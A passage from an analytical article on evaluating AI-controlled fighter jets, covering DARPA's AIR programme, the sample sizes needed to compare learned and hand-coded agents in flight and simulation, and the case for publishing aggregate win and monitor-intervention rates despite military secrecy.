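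DARPA hasn't announced a hand-coded competitor, though adding one would probably cost little compared with the more than $132 million already invested in AIR. The VENOM kit could presumably connect a hand-coded agent to the jet as easily as a learned one. A pilot could then fly the same scenario against both agents on the same day.

Flight tests alone can't supply enough fights for the comparison. HAVE HEAT completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, and at that rate 194 decisive fights would take about 58 flights. With four aircraft on each side and three decisive fights per flight, they would take 65 flights, or 520 sorties. Most of the comparison therefore has to be done in simulation, with flights to check the simulator. If the simulator predicts a 60 per cent win rate, 40 flown fights would test that prediction to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large error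 but not a small one.

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme could help provide this evidence because the Air Force buys its mission software separately from the aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Two rival software packages could fly the same jet on the same mission, so a difference in results would come from the software. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that the Air Force also planned to fly both of its uncrewed designs alongside crewed fighters at the Emerald Flag exercise in 2026. Such an exercise can help show whether pilots can work with the software, but it has too few repeated fights to compare win rates.

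Outsiders may never see the results. Officials have already refused to say how many dogfights the X-62A won, and DARPA declined to tell Aerospace America who developed the AIR agents. Everstine reported in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Autonomy Contracts* that the Air Force also wouldn't name the five companies it hired to write software for its uncrewed jets.

Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy with a copy of the program could train an attacker against it, and even a description of a known weakness would help. But the Air Force could publish how many fights it ran between learned and hand-coded pilots, how often the learned pilot won, and how often the monitor stepped in for each. Those figures wouldn't reveal how either program flies or how far its radar reaches. Evaluators with security clearance who are independent of the developers could check them against the full records.
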